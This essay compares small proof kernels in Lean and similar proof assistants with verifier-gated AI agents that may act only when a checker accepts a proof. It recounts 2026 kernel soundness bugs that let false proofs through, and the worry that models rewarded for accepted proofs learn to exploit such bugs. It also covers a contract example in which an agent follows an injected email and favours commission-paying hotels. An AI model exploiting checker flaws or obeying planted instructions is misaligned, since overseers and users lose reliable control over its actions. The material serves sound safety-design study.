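# Verifier-Gated AI Agents and the Small Proof Kernel: Where the Comparison Breaks Down

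## What a small proof kernel does and what it depends on

A proof assistant is a computer program for writing mathematics in a language so exact that a machine can check every step of a proof. Mathematicians use proof assistants to confirm results too long or intricate for referees, and engineers use them to prove that a chip or a piece of software meets its specification. Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly Coq) are among the best known. Most proof assistants have a proof kernel, a small part of the program that alone determines whether something counts as a theorem. The theorems are still valid even if the rest of the program is large and full of bugs.

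Some AI safety researchers have proposed agents that work the same way. A capable but untrusted program suggests an action, and a small checker lets the action run only if a valid proof comes with it. Much of the idea's appeal comes from the success of proof kernels in mathematics.

### Formal proofs and inference rules

A proof in a journal is meant to convince a trained reader and skips steps the reader can fill in, while a formal proof includes every step. Gordon's *From LCF to HOL* describes a formal proof as a sequence in which each member either is an axiom (a statement accepted at the outset) or follows from earlier members by a rule of inference. Each rule permits a step based only on the form of the statements, so applying it doesn't require knowing what they mean.

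Barendregt and Wiedijk's *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* fits the rules of ordinary logic into one small table. In the table, Γ ⊢ A means that the statement A is derivable from the set of assumptions Γ. One rule has Γ ⊢ A & B above a line and Γ ⊢ A below it, meaning that if "A and B" is derivable from Γ, then so is A.

No general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary statement has a proof, but a simple program can decide whether a given text is a proof of a given statement by confirming that every step obeys one of a few rules. Barendregt and Wiedijk point out that the proof may run to several megabytes. The program that checks it is still small enough for a logician to read.

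### A kernel with three rules

Here is a kernel for a logic whose only connecting word is "and". Its three rules come from Barendregt and Wiedijk's table, though the names are new:

- **Start.** If A is one of the assumptions in Γ, return Γ ⊢ A.
- **Split.** Given Γ ⊢ A & B, return Γ ⊢ A or Γ ⊢ B, whichever the caller wants.
- **Join.** Given Γ ⊢ A and Γ ⊢ B, return Γ ⊢ A & B.

In code each rule is a function that returns a theorem, or stops with an error if its input does not fit the pattern. To show that "q and p" follows from "p and q", take "p and q" as the only assumption and make four calls:

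1. Start gives p & q ⊢ p & q.
2. Split, applied to line 1, gives p & q ⊢ q.
3. Split, applied to line 1 again, gives p & q ⊢ p.
4. Join, applied to lines 2 and 3 in that order, gives p & q ⊢ q & p.

A faulty search program might use the kernel to try to prove that "p and q" follows from p alone. Start gives it p ⊢ p. To derive p ⊢ p & q with Join, it also needs p ⊢ q, but Start returns an error for that because q is not among the assumptions. Split returns an error on p ⊢ p, which contains no "and". The program can join p ⊢ p to itself and split the result repeatedly, but it will never produce p ⊢ p & q.

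Start only returns statements that are among the assumptions. Split and Join preserve truth, because "A and B" is true exactly when both halves are true. By induction on the number of calls, every theorem the kernel returns is therefore true whenever its assumptions are, whatever program makes the calls. No sequence of calls can produce p ⊢ p & q, because p can be true while q is false.

The search program might also have a bug that passes lines 2 and 3 to Join in the wrong order. It would then get p & q ⊢ p & q, which is a valid theorem but not the intended one. Someone therefore has to compare the resulting theorem with the goal as first stated. The teaching system in *The kernel and the De Bruijn criterion* does this in its last step and rejects a proof of an easier formula.

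A single bug inside the kernel can do more harm than any amount of bad code outside it. If Join checked only its first input, p ⊢ p would yield p ⊢ p & q, and Split would then yield p ⊢ q, where q can be any statement.

Real kernels are larger, but they can still be small. *The LCF approach to proof* (Harrison, 2005) presents a complete kernel for first-order logic (the logic of "not", "or", "implies", "for all" and "there exists") on a single slide. It has seventeen kinds of axiom and two inference rules. Even "p implies p" is not built in. A short function outside the kernel derives it with five kernel calls, and users can build more powerful functions on top of that one.

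### The LCF architecture and the de Bruijn criterion

The induction above assumed that only the three functions can produce a theorem. Real software has to enforce this, and there are two established ways to do so.

The LCF architecture began as a fix for a memory problem. Robin Milner's 1972 proof checker, Stanford LCF, stored every proof in full, and the proofs filled up the memory. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, recalls that dozens of researchers shared the machine, which could address little more than one megabyte. For the successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and throw the proofs away. Gordon compares this to a lecturer with a small blackboard who rubs out the early steps to make room for later ones.

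Once the steps are gone, the system still needs a way to tell a theorem from a formula that somebody typed in. Milner provided one by making "theorem" a protected data type in a new programming language, ML. Code outside the kernel can hold, read and pass along a theorem, but only the kernel's functions can make one, and ML's type checker rejects any program that tries to get around them. This design is called the LCF architecture. In the toy example, only line 4 stays in memory, and its type is the evidence that lines 1 to 3 once existed.

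Most of what a user of such a system works with lies outside the kernel. A tactic, for example, is a program that breaks a goal into subgoals that are supposed to be enough to prove it. *From LCF to Isabelle/HOL* (Paulson, Nipkow and Wenzel, 2019) notes that a tactic is not guaranteed to deliver the promised theorem. If it doesn't, the user loses only time.

The other way is to keep the proof. N. G. de Bruijn's AUTOMATH, which dates from 1968, required users to supply every detail, and de Bruijn stressed that a small program could then check the result. A system satisfies the de Bruijn criterion if it can output full proofs for a small independent program to check. Such a system would save the four lines above to a file, and anyone could write a checker for it. Lean takes this approach. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that it constructs explicit proofs and passes them to a small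 kernel, whereas Isabelle/HOL uses the LCF approach. Lean (2026) also lists independent kernels written in Rust and in Lean itself. If two of them give different results for the same proof, at least one has a bug.

Under the de Bruijn criterion, a sceptic must trust the logic and a checker that they can write themselves. Under the LCF architecture, they must trust the kernel inside somebody else's program and the type system of the language it is written in. *QED at Large* (2020) traces the soundness of the whole approach to that type system. Paulson, who has worked on LCF systems since the 1980s, concedes that they produce no certificate for an outsider to check.

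Paulson (2026) still thinks that keeping proofs is a waste. In *Why not just use Lean?*, he complains of tens of megabytes spent on "giant terms that denote nothing", since the kernel has already checked each step. Andrej Bauer largely agrees in *What is a formal proof?*, published on Mathematics and Computation. He argues that performing a step is as hard as checking it, so a second implementation of the kernel adds more confidence than a written-out derivation, which adds none. Günter Rote objected in the comments that a stored proof can confirm a result even if the complicated system behind it is buggy. His example was the formal proof of the Kepler conjecture (on the densest packing of spheres), which came to about 100 megabytes compressed and ran much faster than the original scripts.

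Bauer is probably right when mathematicians share a system and a library. Rote's point matters more when the person relying on a proof has reason to distrust whoever supplied it, as is usually the case with agents.

### Why the source of a proof does not matter

In both designs, whether a theorem is accepted does not depend on who or what found the proof. *50 years of proof assistants* (Paulson, 2025) quotes the 1979 Edinburgh LCF manual, which states that values of the theorem type are theorems "whatever complex procedures are defined". Its writers had in mind tactics that a colleague might program, but the guarantee applies equally to a language model. In *ProofSketcher* (2026), a model writes a proof sketch, the kernel expands the sketch into obligations, and the model is never trusted.

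The proposer can be cleverer than everyone who relies on it, and nobody has to follow how it found the proof. It can also be hostile. *A Trustworthy Proof Checker* (Appel, Michael and colleagues, 2003) assumes an adversary and concludes that it can safely supply only the proof. The logic and the statement to be proved must reach the checker by a trusted route, because the adversary could otherwise slip in an inconsistent axiom or substitute a vacuous statement. Lean's reference manual classes unreviewed AI-generated proofs as "malicious", along with code meant to deceive, and prescribes stricter checks for them.

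Extra cleverness can help a hostile proposer find a flaw in the trusted part. In July 2026, for example, Lean fixed a kernel bug that let a malicious program prove any statement (Lean, 2026).

A kernel also cannot judge whether a formal statement means what its author claims. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) separates the question "Is it a theorem?", which is formal and can be settled by a machine, from "What theorem is it?", which requires a human reader to compare the formal statement with the author's informal claim. The reader can skip the proof, however long, but still needs to read the statement, the definitions behind it and any outstanding assumptions.

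### Four conditions

This arrangement works in mathematics because four conditions hold there. A designer who wants to use it for an agent has to ask whether each one still holds.

A small proof kernel depends on closed formal semantics, meaning that the rules and definitions fix everything a mathematical claim is about. No further fact about p and q could invalidate the toy theorem. Claims about physical things lack this protection. Pollack observes that even verified hardware is correct only relative to a model of the physical world, and the model is never complete. When Appel and colleagues built a checker for programs on a Sparc processor, their trusted specification came to 1,865 lines, more than the rest of the trusted code combined. Of those lines, 1,465 describe the processor, which, unlike many physical things, comes with a manual.

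A proof kernel checks whether each step fits a rule, and the result is always yes or no. It doesn't search for proofs, so checking one usually takes far less computation than finding it did. Checking can still be slow, because some systems leave long computations for the checker to redo. Bauer also notes that an adversary could send proofs designed to waste the checker's time, and one commenter suggested a cancel button as a remedy.

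A wrong proof has no side effects and wastes only time, so a search program can fail a million times and still be useful. Even in mathematics, avoiding side effects takes some care, because proofs often arrive as programs. According to Lean's manual, tactics can perform arbitrary actions when they run, and merely building a malicious library can compromise the user's computer. The manual's strictest procedure therefore builds the proof in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment), exports it as plain data and replays it through the kernel outside the sandbox.

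**A stable statement.** A theorem includes its assumptions, so once checked it stays proved. If someone later changes a definition, the result is a new statement that needs its own check, and the old theorem still holds for the old definition. This lets libraries grow, because new proofs can use existing theorems without proving them again. Lean's main library, Mathlib, has over 266,000 theorems, according to MIT lecture notes. By contrast, the claim that an action is safe can become false when circumstances change.

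A verifier-gated agent is an AI agent whose proposed actions run only if a checker accepts a certificate about them. A certificate is a proof or other checkable evidence. The proposer generates the actions and their certificates, and it may be highly capable and wholly untrusted. The checker is a trusted program that accepts or rejects certificates but does not search for them.

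## How reliable proof kernels have been in mathematics

For many years, people found very few soundness bugs in Lean, meaning faults that let a kernel accept a proof of something false. One such bug is enough to let any statement through, as with the faulty Join in the toy kernel. Breitner, who works on Lean's proof checkers, writes in *Riemann con leche* (2026) that two things changed in 2026. AI models became very good at finding bugs, and they began to write such long proofs that some people wondered whether a model might exploit a bug instead of finding a real proof. Proof kernels therefore faced in 2026 the same conditions that an agent's checker would have to withstand.

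### The bugs of 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with help from human experts, found seven ways to prove a falsehood in Rocq. The search, which Tristan Stérin described in a post, found none in Lean's official kernel.

Lean's clean record lasted four months, until 22 July, when its developers fixed a soundness bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The bug worked only if hostile code ran in the same process as the kernel. Such code already had more direct ways to get a bad proof accepted, according to the Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.32.1* (2026).

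Three days later, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI assistance. The conjecture says that if you start with any positive whole number and repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd, you will always reach 1. Extensive testing had never turned up a counterexample. Lean's official kernel accepted Kumar's proof, and so did a week-old copy of nanoda, the main independent checker for Lean.

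The proof was false. On 28 July Kiran Gopinathan reduced it to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. The developers posted a fix one hour later, according to *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* by Lean's creator, de Moura (2026). A patched version came out the same day.

The fault was in how the kernel handled one complicated kind of definition. The kernel built a simpler version of the definition and checked only that. In some cases the simpler version left out part of the original, so a hostile program could put something invalid in the part the kernel never checked. De Moura considers this a programming mistake, not a flaw in Lean's logic. Lean's outer layers do check the missing part, but Kumar's code bypassed them and gave the definition directly to the kernel.

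Nanoda also checked that part, but the old copy had an unrelated bug that nanoda's maintainers had fixed a week before Gopinathan's report. Kumar's proof exploited both bugs, because the piece that the official kernel skipped was one that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. A third checker, lean4lean, shared the official kernel's bug because its code for these definitions was ported from the official code.

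In August, Daniel Selsam of OpenAI searched the kernel with an AI system specialised in cybersecurity and found several more bugs, all of which nanoda caught. The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.33.1* (2026), from 21 August, describe a later false proof that both the official kernel and nanoda accepted. The same release fixed a fault in Lean's memory management and replaced an old version of the library it used for large-number arithmetic. Either the fault or the old library could have led to a false theorem even if the kernel's own code had been correct.

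### Several kernels instead of one

Lean's developers have long recommended running a proof through several independent kernels, since a false proof then has to get past all of them. This protection depends on the kernels having different bugs. Lean4lean gave no extra protection against the Collatz proof because it contained a copy of the relevant code. Nanoda, a separate program in another language, would have caught the proof if the version used had been up to date.

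In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (30 July 2026), on the blog Machine Logic, Paulson compared stored proofs to a spare car that you tow everywhere in case of a breakdown, and that doesn't work either when your car breaks down. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had detected a soundness error that got past a proof assistant's kernel. By 21 August, however, nanoda had rejected the false proofs that exploited several of the newly found bugs, although all of these came from people hunting for bugs on purpose.

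His other complaint, that systems like Lean put too much in the kernel, has held up better. Set theory and the simpler logic behind the HOL family of proof assistants start from a few principles. Users derive complicated definitions from these outside the kernel, where a mistake can't produce a contradiction. This is tedious, but it would have kept the code that failed in July out of the kernel. Paulson admits that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. For people who care most about soundness, he recommends HOL Light, HOL4 or Candle, a version of HOL Light with a proof of its own correctness. Lean's developers seem to accept some of this, as they are now simplifying the kernel's logic and working on smaller kernels.

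### Comparator

The search program in the toy example could produce a valid theorem other than the one it was asked for. A human reader can easily miss such a switch in a long AI-written proof, especially since Lean lets a file redefine its own notation and even change what the word "theorem" does.

The tool Comparator guards against this. The user writes the intended statement in a short trusted file called the challenge. Like the strict procedure in Lean's manual, Comparator builds the untrusted proof in a sandbox and exports it as plain data for the kernel to check. It also compares the exported theorem with the one in the challenge. *can you hear the shape of a lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post, describes the exported file as a narrow channel that any attack on the kernel must pass through.

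Comparator keeps the untrusted file and the kernel in separate processes, because code in the file could otherwise tamper with the kernel's memory. Hulin's bug needed that access, so it did not affect people who used Comparator. After the Collatz episode, some people suggested restricting what Lean files can do. De Moura rejected the idea, because an attacker can also write Lean's compiled files directly or alter memory. He thinks the kernel has to reject bad input by itself, in a separate process.

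Checking a proof in a separate process doesn't help if the kernel itself wrongly accepts the exported proof, as it did with the Collatz bug. The Lean Language Reference's notes on *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) list five soundness bugs, including the two from July, and a possible sixth. Two of the five could let an invalid proof pass Comparator when it was used without an outside checker such as nanoda. Comparator also doesn't check whether the challenge states the intended theorem, so a wrongly formalised statement gets through.

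### Kernels with proofs of their own

The Lean Kernel Arena is a public table that compares how different kernels perform on the same tests. Breitner counted 36 entries in early December 2026, including programs written in C++, Rust, Haskell, C# and assembly language. Lean's developers added tests based on the Collatz exploit, so anyone who writes a new kernel can check whether it has the same flaw.

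Tests only catch the kinds of mistake that somebody has thought of. A proof that the kernel accepts nothing false would cover the rest, and Mario Carneiro has long been working toward one with lean4lean, a Lean kernel written in Lean. The project includes a formal account of Lean's logic and a proof, still incomplete, that the kernel follows it. *Lean4Lean* (2024) reported a proof of correctness for parts of the kernel, and the work had already exposed one soundness bug. When Kumar published his false proof, the consistency proof did not yet cover the kind of definition he exploited. De Moura thinks Carneiro would have found the bug when he tried to complete that part.

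Breitner supervised Claude models as they wrote another kernel, con-leche, and proved it consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted in set theory, so con-leche can never accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel has checked this proof, so nobody has to trust the models that wrote it.

This is a little circular, since a bug in the official kernel could in principle have let through a faulty proof about con-leche. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could also have bugs. To guard against these, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and prove that the translation follows the same algorithm. The Rust version, con-ron, depends on a different compiler, and a false proof would need to exploit a fault in both. In October, de Moura (2026) announced in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* that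 Lean comes with con-leche, con-ron, nanoda and lean4lean, and that one command runs a project through all of them.

### The Riemann proof

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, too long for a human to referee in the usual way. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that by that evening the proof checkers nanoda and con-leche had both accepted the full exported proof, and lean4lean had accepted all 175,187 of its files.

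The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) declared full confidence in the result. Dozens of people had built the proof and obtained the same export file. Two separate tools had confirmed that the theorem matched Mathlib's statement, which experts had vetted beforehand.

Few proofs get this much attention. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45 percent of them with Lean code. In November, Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) noted that nobody had yet run the same tests on them systematically.

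The two people behind the LessWrong post have bet $256 on how long a false proof could survive expert scrutiny. One of them expects that within a year an AI-written false proof of a significant result will pass Comparator and take experienced Lean users at least 48 hours to expose. His main reason is that AI companies will train models by rewarding them for proofs that Lean accepts, which tends to produce models that cheat. The other, who works for the Mathlib Initiative, also expects more bugs and more cheating, but he thinks false proofs break easily under inspection. The exported file can do nothing to the person examining it, and experts can inspect it in many ways. For example, Lean immediately gives an error if you write out the bad definition from the Collatz proof as ordinary Lean code.

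Breitner has yet to see an AI agent exploit a Lean bug without being told to. This is reassuring about current models, but a designer who relies on it is trusting the agent that proposes the proofs, and the kernel was supposed to make that trust unnecessary.

### Rechecking an action

The false Collatz proof took up some people's time but did no other harm. The fault was in one part of the code, and anyone could reproduce it by running the same file. Once the developers had fixed it, users could recheck their old proofs with the new kernel, since a proof file contains everything the kernel needs. Any proof that had relied on the bug would then fail.

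Suppose an agent's checker had used the July kernel, and on 26 July the agent made a payment with a certificate that exploited the bug. Engineers could fix the checker just as quickly, and they could reproduce the error if they had saved the certificate and the description of the world it referred to. Rechecking every saved certificate would show them which past actions had gone ahead without a valid proof, but it would not recover the money.

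The delay in reporting the bug matters too, because an agent that knew of it could have obtained approval for any action in the meantime. Kumar's proof was public for three days before anyone reported the bug, and the faulty code was older than that. The proof drew experts because it claimed to settle a famous problem, but an agent might produce thousands of certificates a day for routine actions, and probably nobody would read them.

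Mathematicians can accept a theorem today and check it with more kernels next month. An agent's extra kernels have to run before it acts, and it should act only if all of them accept the certificate. Even then, a checker that used only the official kernel and nanoda would have passed the false proof that both accepted in August.

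## Agent designs that check a proof before acting

Operating systems often have to run code from strangers. The usual protection is to supervise the code while it runs, which slows it down. Necula and Lee (1996), in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking*, suggested checking a proof instead. The operating system publishes a safety policy, and an application supplies machine code together with a formal proof that the code obeys the policy. The system checks the proof once and then runs the code unsupervised. (The "kernel" in their title is the core of an operating system, which has nothing to do with a proof kernel.)

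They named this proof-carrying code. It gave a proof checker control over what a computer does, whereas the kernel of a proof assistant only determines what counts as a theorem. AI agent designs apply the same idea to individual actions, such as sending an email or making a payment.

### Proof-carrying code

Necula worked out the details in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997). A code producer, who may be hostile, sends a program to a code consumer. The consumer's safety policy contains rules that list the permitted operations and the conditions for each, and an interface that describes what will be true when the program starts and what the program must make true before it finishes.

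The consumer uses a simple procedure to turn the program into a long logical formula, the verification condition, which has a proof only if the program follows the policy. Each instruction adds a part to the formula. For example, an instruction that loads a word from memory adds the claim that the program may read that address.

The producer computes this formula, proves it and attaches the proof to the program. The consumer recomputes the formula from the program it received and checks the proof against it. This protects against tampering because altering the program in transit usually changes the formula, so the proof no longer matches. If the proof still matches, the altered program is also safe. The consumer doesn't need to know who wrote the program and only has to trust the checking procedure and the policy.

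Necula tried this on a short routine for the DEC Alpha processor that adds up the numbers in a list. The proof shows that the routine reads only memory it has permission to read and returns a whole number. It doesn't show that the sum is correct, so a routine that always returned zero would satisfy the same policy.

One proof covers every run of such a program, because a processor executes an instruction the same way each time. The consumer also owns the memory that the policy protects. An agent that books a hotel has neither advantage. The outcome of a booking depends on other people's systems, and the price or the number of free rooms may change while the agent is writing its proof.

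### The suggester-verifier agent

In 2014, Fallenstein and Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute described a much more abstract agent in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*. They wanted to study agents that rewrite their own code.

Their agent makes one observation, o, and then takes one action. It has a fallback policy, an ordinary program that gives a default action, fallback(o), for every observation. It also has a suggester, a clever but not fully trusted program that plays the part of the proposer. The suggester returns either an error or an action a with a formal proof of this statement:

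EU(o, a) ≥ EU(o, fallback(o))

Here EU(o, a) is the expected utility of taking action a after observing o. It is the average of how good the possible outcomes are, weighted by how likely they are, and lies between 0 and 1. The agent checks the proof and takes action a if the proof is valid. If the suggester returns an error or an invalid proof, the agent takes fallback(o).

Suppose the agent runs a greenhouse. It observes a clear evening sky, and it can either leave the roof vent open, which is the fallback, or close it. The definition of EU gives a 0.3 probability of frost after such an evening and rates the outcomes as follows:

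| Action | Frost (0.3) | No frost (0.7) | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the vent open (fallback) | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.69 |
| Close the vent | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.83 |

The suggester proposes closing the vent and attaches a proof that 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.8 (0.83) is at least 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.9 (0.69). The checker confirms the proof and the agent closes the vent. If the proof contained an error, the agent would leave the vent open, although closing it is the better choice. If closing the vent were the fallback and a hostile suggester wanted it open, the suggester would need a proof that 0.69 is at least 0.83, which doesn't exist in a consistent theory.

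So the agent takes either the fallback action or one that provably scores at least as well. It can't do worse than its fallback, provided that the theory the suggester's proofs use proves only true statements and that EU is right.

The checker can't test whether EU is right. The agent has only a definition of the function, written in the language of set theory, and never measures expected utility. The suggester reasons from that definition and doesn't have to calculate the two values. If closing the vent scored higher in both kinds of weather, the suggester could prove the inequality without using the probability of frost.

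The definition contains almost everything the agent assumes about the world. If frost actually follows only 5 percent of clear evenings, leaving the vent open is worth 0.865 and closing it is worth 0.805, so an agent that closes the vent does worse on average than its fallback would. The proof is still valid because it is about the definition, which sets the probability of frost at 0.3.

The guarantee also compares only averages, so an action with a small chance of disaster can pass if its other outcomes are good enough. And it is only as good as the fallback. Fallenstein and Soares suggest "do nothing" as the initial fallback, which is unlikely to destroy the world but would let the plants die on a frosty night.

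Fallenstein and Soares call it "not a realistic assumption" that an agent would reason about its environment by formal logic. They think logic is better suited to reasoning about source code, including the code of the agent's own future versions. Their design closely resembles Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a program that rewrites itself only after proving that the change is worthwhile. Both face the Löbian obstacle, which can stop an agent from approving even an obviously safe successor.

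### Guaranteed safe AI

Ten years later, *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed a more practical programme. An AI system would come with a world model that describes mathematically how the system affects the world, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that produces a quantitative guarantee. The guarantee may be a proof that the system never violates the specification, or an upper bound on the probability that it does.

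Either way, it holds relative to the world model. The definition therefore requires the model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, to allow too many possibilities rather than too few.

One of their examples is a self-driving car. The specification is a ranked set of driving rules, and the world model covers the car's other parts, the road, the weather and the people nearby. While the car drives, monitors check whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over and follows a smaller set of safety rules. The greenhouse agent has a similar fallback, but uses it when it has no valid proof.

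"Verifier" means more here than "checker" does in a verifier-gated agent, because the verifier must also produce the guarantee. It may examine the whole AI system in advance or only the system's outputs. If it examines only the outputs, and those outputs are proposed actions, the system is a verifier-gated agent.

Dalrymple and colleagues grade each of the three parts by how much safety it would provide if it worked:

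| Part | Near the bottom | In the middle | At the top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0 to 5) | 1: a black-box simulator trained on data | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 5: no model, because the specification covers every possible world |
| Safety specification (0 to 7) | 1: a pool of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for a few limited properties | 7: everything people might want, in all contexts |
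| Verifier (0 to 10) | 1: ad hoc tests | 5: automated attacks that use the system's internal states | 10: a proof short enough for people to read |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* requires a verifier at level 8 or above for strong guarantees. A level 9 verifier gives a reliable upper bound on the probability of failure, which can include a proof that the probability is zero. According to the paper, level 9 is enough for formal proofs because a few hundred lines of human-written code can check a proof that nobody could read. This is the argument for a small proof kernel, but it applies only to the verifier. If an agent has a level 9 verifier and a level 1 world model, its proofs are reliable only as statements about a simulator that nobody understands.

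They also give a formula for how model error weakens a proof's guarantee. Suppose the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and somebody proves that the system meets its specification for n steps. The probability that it actually does is then at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001 and n is 1,000, this lower bound is about 0.37, so even a flawless proof would guarantee safety with a probability of only 37 percent, although the true probability could be higher.

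Dalrymple launched ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, a £59 million British research programme, partly to build support for letting powerful AI act only through such "gatekeepers". In the programme's revised plan of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, its new director Nora Ammann explained that AI had since advanced faster than the planners expected and that international agreement on gatekeepers looked less likely. The programme now concentrates on verification tools and cybersecurity, and is funding eight cybersecurity projects with £22 million.

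### Proof-Carrying Contracts

*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) has since set out a detailed design for a verifier-gated agent. In its main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and a visa. The family can't inspect the agency's agent, which may prefer hotels that pay the agency a commission.

The two sides sign a formal contract whose conditions must hold at all times. The agent may commit at most €2,000, including fees. It may send the passport only to the designated consulate. It may book only hotels with a recorded rating of at least 7 out of 10, generated by an AI model and prompt that both sides fixed in advance.

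The agency's agent works inside the Airlock, a sealed environment whose software both sides can check. The Airlock holds the passport and the agency's €300 fee, and its tools are the agent's only way to act on the outside world. The agent may call a tool at any time, but each call must include a proof written in Lean.

Suppose the agent wants to book Hotel Aurora, which has a rating of 8, for the first night at €900. This is what happens:

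1. The agent submits the call, book("Aurora", 1, 900), with a proof.
2. The Airlock works out the statement that this proof has to establish, which is the call's obligation. It does so from the contract, from what the agent can currently see, and from a model of the booking tool that describes every state that could arise during or after the call.
3. Lean's kernel checks whether the proof establishes the obligation.
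4. If it does, the Airlock runs the call once and records €900 as committed. If it doesn't, nothing runs and the agent gets an error message.

The obligation has an exact form. Write C(s) if state s satisfies the contract, and D(i, s, s′) if the tool's model allows state s′ to arise when the tool runs with input i from state s. For every state s that satisfies the contract and is consistent with what the agent sees, two things must be true:

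- D(i, s, s′) holds for at least one s′.
- C(s′) holds for every s′ with D(i, s, s′).

Without the first condition, a call would pass automatically if the model listed no outcomes for it, because "every outcome satisfies the contract" is true when there are no outcomes. The second condition requires the agent to prove that the contract still holds under every outcome the model allows, including a booking that is still pending or that the hotel refuses.

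For Hotel Aurora the proof is easy. The agent commits at most €900, the rating of 8 is high enough, and the agent doesn't send the passport anywhere. If the agent then tried to book another hotel for €1,200, the total would be €2,100, and no valid proof would exist.

The agent in the example first tries to book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission, but the call fails because no rating has been recorded. It asks for a rating and gets a 5, then asks again and gets the same 5 because the Airlock reuses the recorded verdict. The agent later tries to follow an emailed instruction to send the passport to a different address, but that call fails because the address isn't on the approved list. The Airlock blocks both calls without detecting the conflict of interest or the malicious email.

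When all three nights and the visa are in place, the agent can prove it has reached the contract's goal. The Airlock then releases the €300 without asking the family.

The Airlock writes the theorem statement itself, so the agent also can't swap in an easier one, the danger that led Lean's developers to Comparator. Between calls, a control routine monitors the contract and ends it with a refund if the visa is refused or the 30-day deadline gets too close. This routine serves as a fallback policy, but it runs throughout rather than only after a proof fails.

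Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the contract holds at every instant, whatever the agent does. Their argument is an induction like the one for the toy kernel. The contract starts in a state that satisfies its conditions, and every accepted call and every control step keeps it there. The toy kernel needed only three correct functions and a guarantee that nothing else could make a theorem. For an agent acting in the world, the argument needs seven assumptions:

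1. Checker soundness: if the checker accepts a proof, the statement is true.
2. Coverage: the model of each tool includes every state that the tool can really bring about.
3. Control: the control routine starts the contract in a permitted state and keeps it in one between calls.
4. Execution: the Airlock runs as designed, so an accepted proof allows one run of exactly the call it is about.
5. Fidelity: the Airlock's records remain a valid description of the world.
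6. Adequacy: whenever the records satisfy the contract, the world is safe in the sense the parties intended.
7. Isolation: the agent can affect the world only through calls that the Airlock runs.

A small proof kernel directly supports only the first. It can help with some of the others, since a Lean proof could show that the control routine respects the contract, or that the contract's conditions imply a formal definition of safety. But those proofs are also about models. If a hotel adds a fee that its booking service promised not to charge, the family may pay more than €2,000 even though every proof was correct.

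None of the seven assumptions requires the agent to be honest or competent. Isolation concerns the barriers around the agent, so once the other assumptions hold for a given set of tools, the family can replace one agent with another and keep the guarantee. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest that the parties record who is responsible for each assumption before they sign. The payment company, for example, would be responsible for its own charge limits.

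Their definitions and theorems have Lean proofs, but they haven't yet tested whether people can write such contracts correctly or whether agents can find the proofs in time.

### Other designs from 2026

Some designs put a formal check between the AI model and its tools without requiring a proof from the model. In *LEANGUARD* (2026), the agent makes an ordinary tool call, and the guard looks up the facts its policy needs in the system's own records, so a note claiming the customer has already approved a refund has no effect. An agent that is bad at proofs can still use such a system. The disadvantage, which Ciliberto and colleagues note for policy engines in general, is that the rules must be simple enough for a program to decide on the spot. Someone also has to show that every action the rules permit is safe.

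Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Provably Secure Agent Guardrail*, object to proofs written by the model because the proof may not match the action that eventually runs. Their system derives the check from the action itself, using an SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical constraints can all be true together. In two test scenarios it stopped every attack and raised no false alarms, and in one of them the core check took 0.44 milliseconds on average. The Airlock also takes its statement from the call itself, so the objection applies there only if something can change the call after the check, which the execution assumption rules out.

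The label "proof-carrying" doesn't always refer to formal proofs. In Proof-Carrying Agent Actions, a 2026 scheme, the proofs are approval receipts and similar records, as Ciliberto and colleagues note. These records can be useful in an investigation, but a proof kernel can't check them.

Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies and found no system that gave a formal guarantee for a whole task. Run-time checks covered single steps or short sequences. Their searches ended in August, before Proof-Carrying Contracts appeared. In theory, that design goes further, because its conditions hold for as long as the contract runs and the agency gets paid only after proof that the job is done.

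At least one experiment has tested Lean-checked actions. In *Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines*, Koomullil (2026) had a language model propose file operations in a test environment and used Lean to check each one against written conditions. The Lean check blocked 67 percent of the unsafe actions that Koomullil had planted, compared with 28 percent for a simple list of forbidden commands. The Lean check never blocked a legitimate deletion or similar operation, but it fell well short of the 95 percent target set in advance. The remaining unsafe actions got through because the written conditions didn't cover them, and the logs showed which conditions needed extending.

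## Describing the world the checker reasons about

Building a verifier-gated agent starts with writing a world model, a description of what the agent's actions do. A proof that a booking keeps the family within its €2,000 budget needs a premise about what booking does, and the checker takes that premise from the world model. A proof kernel works without a world model.

The toy kernel has a closed formal semantics. Its rule Split, for example, is correct because of how logicians defined "and", and no discovery about the world could show otherwise.

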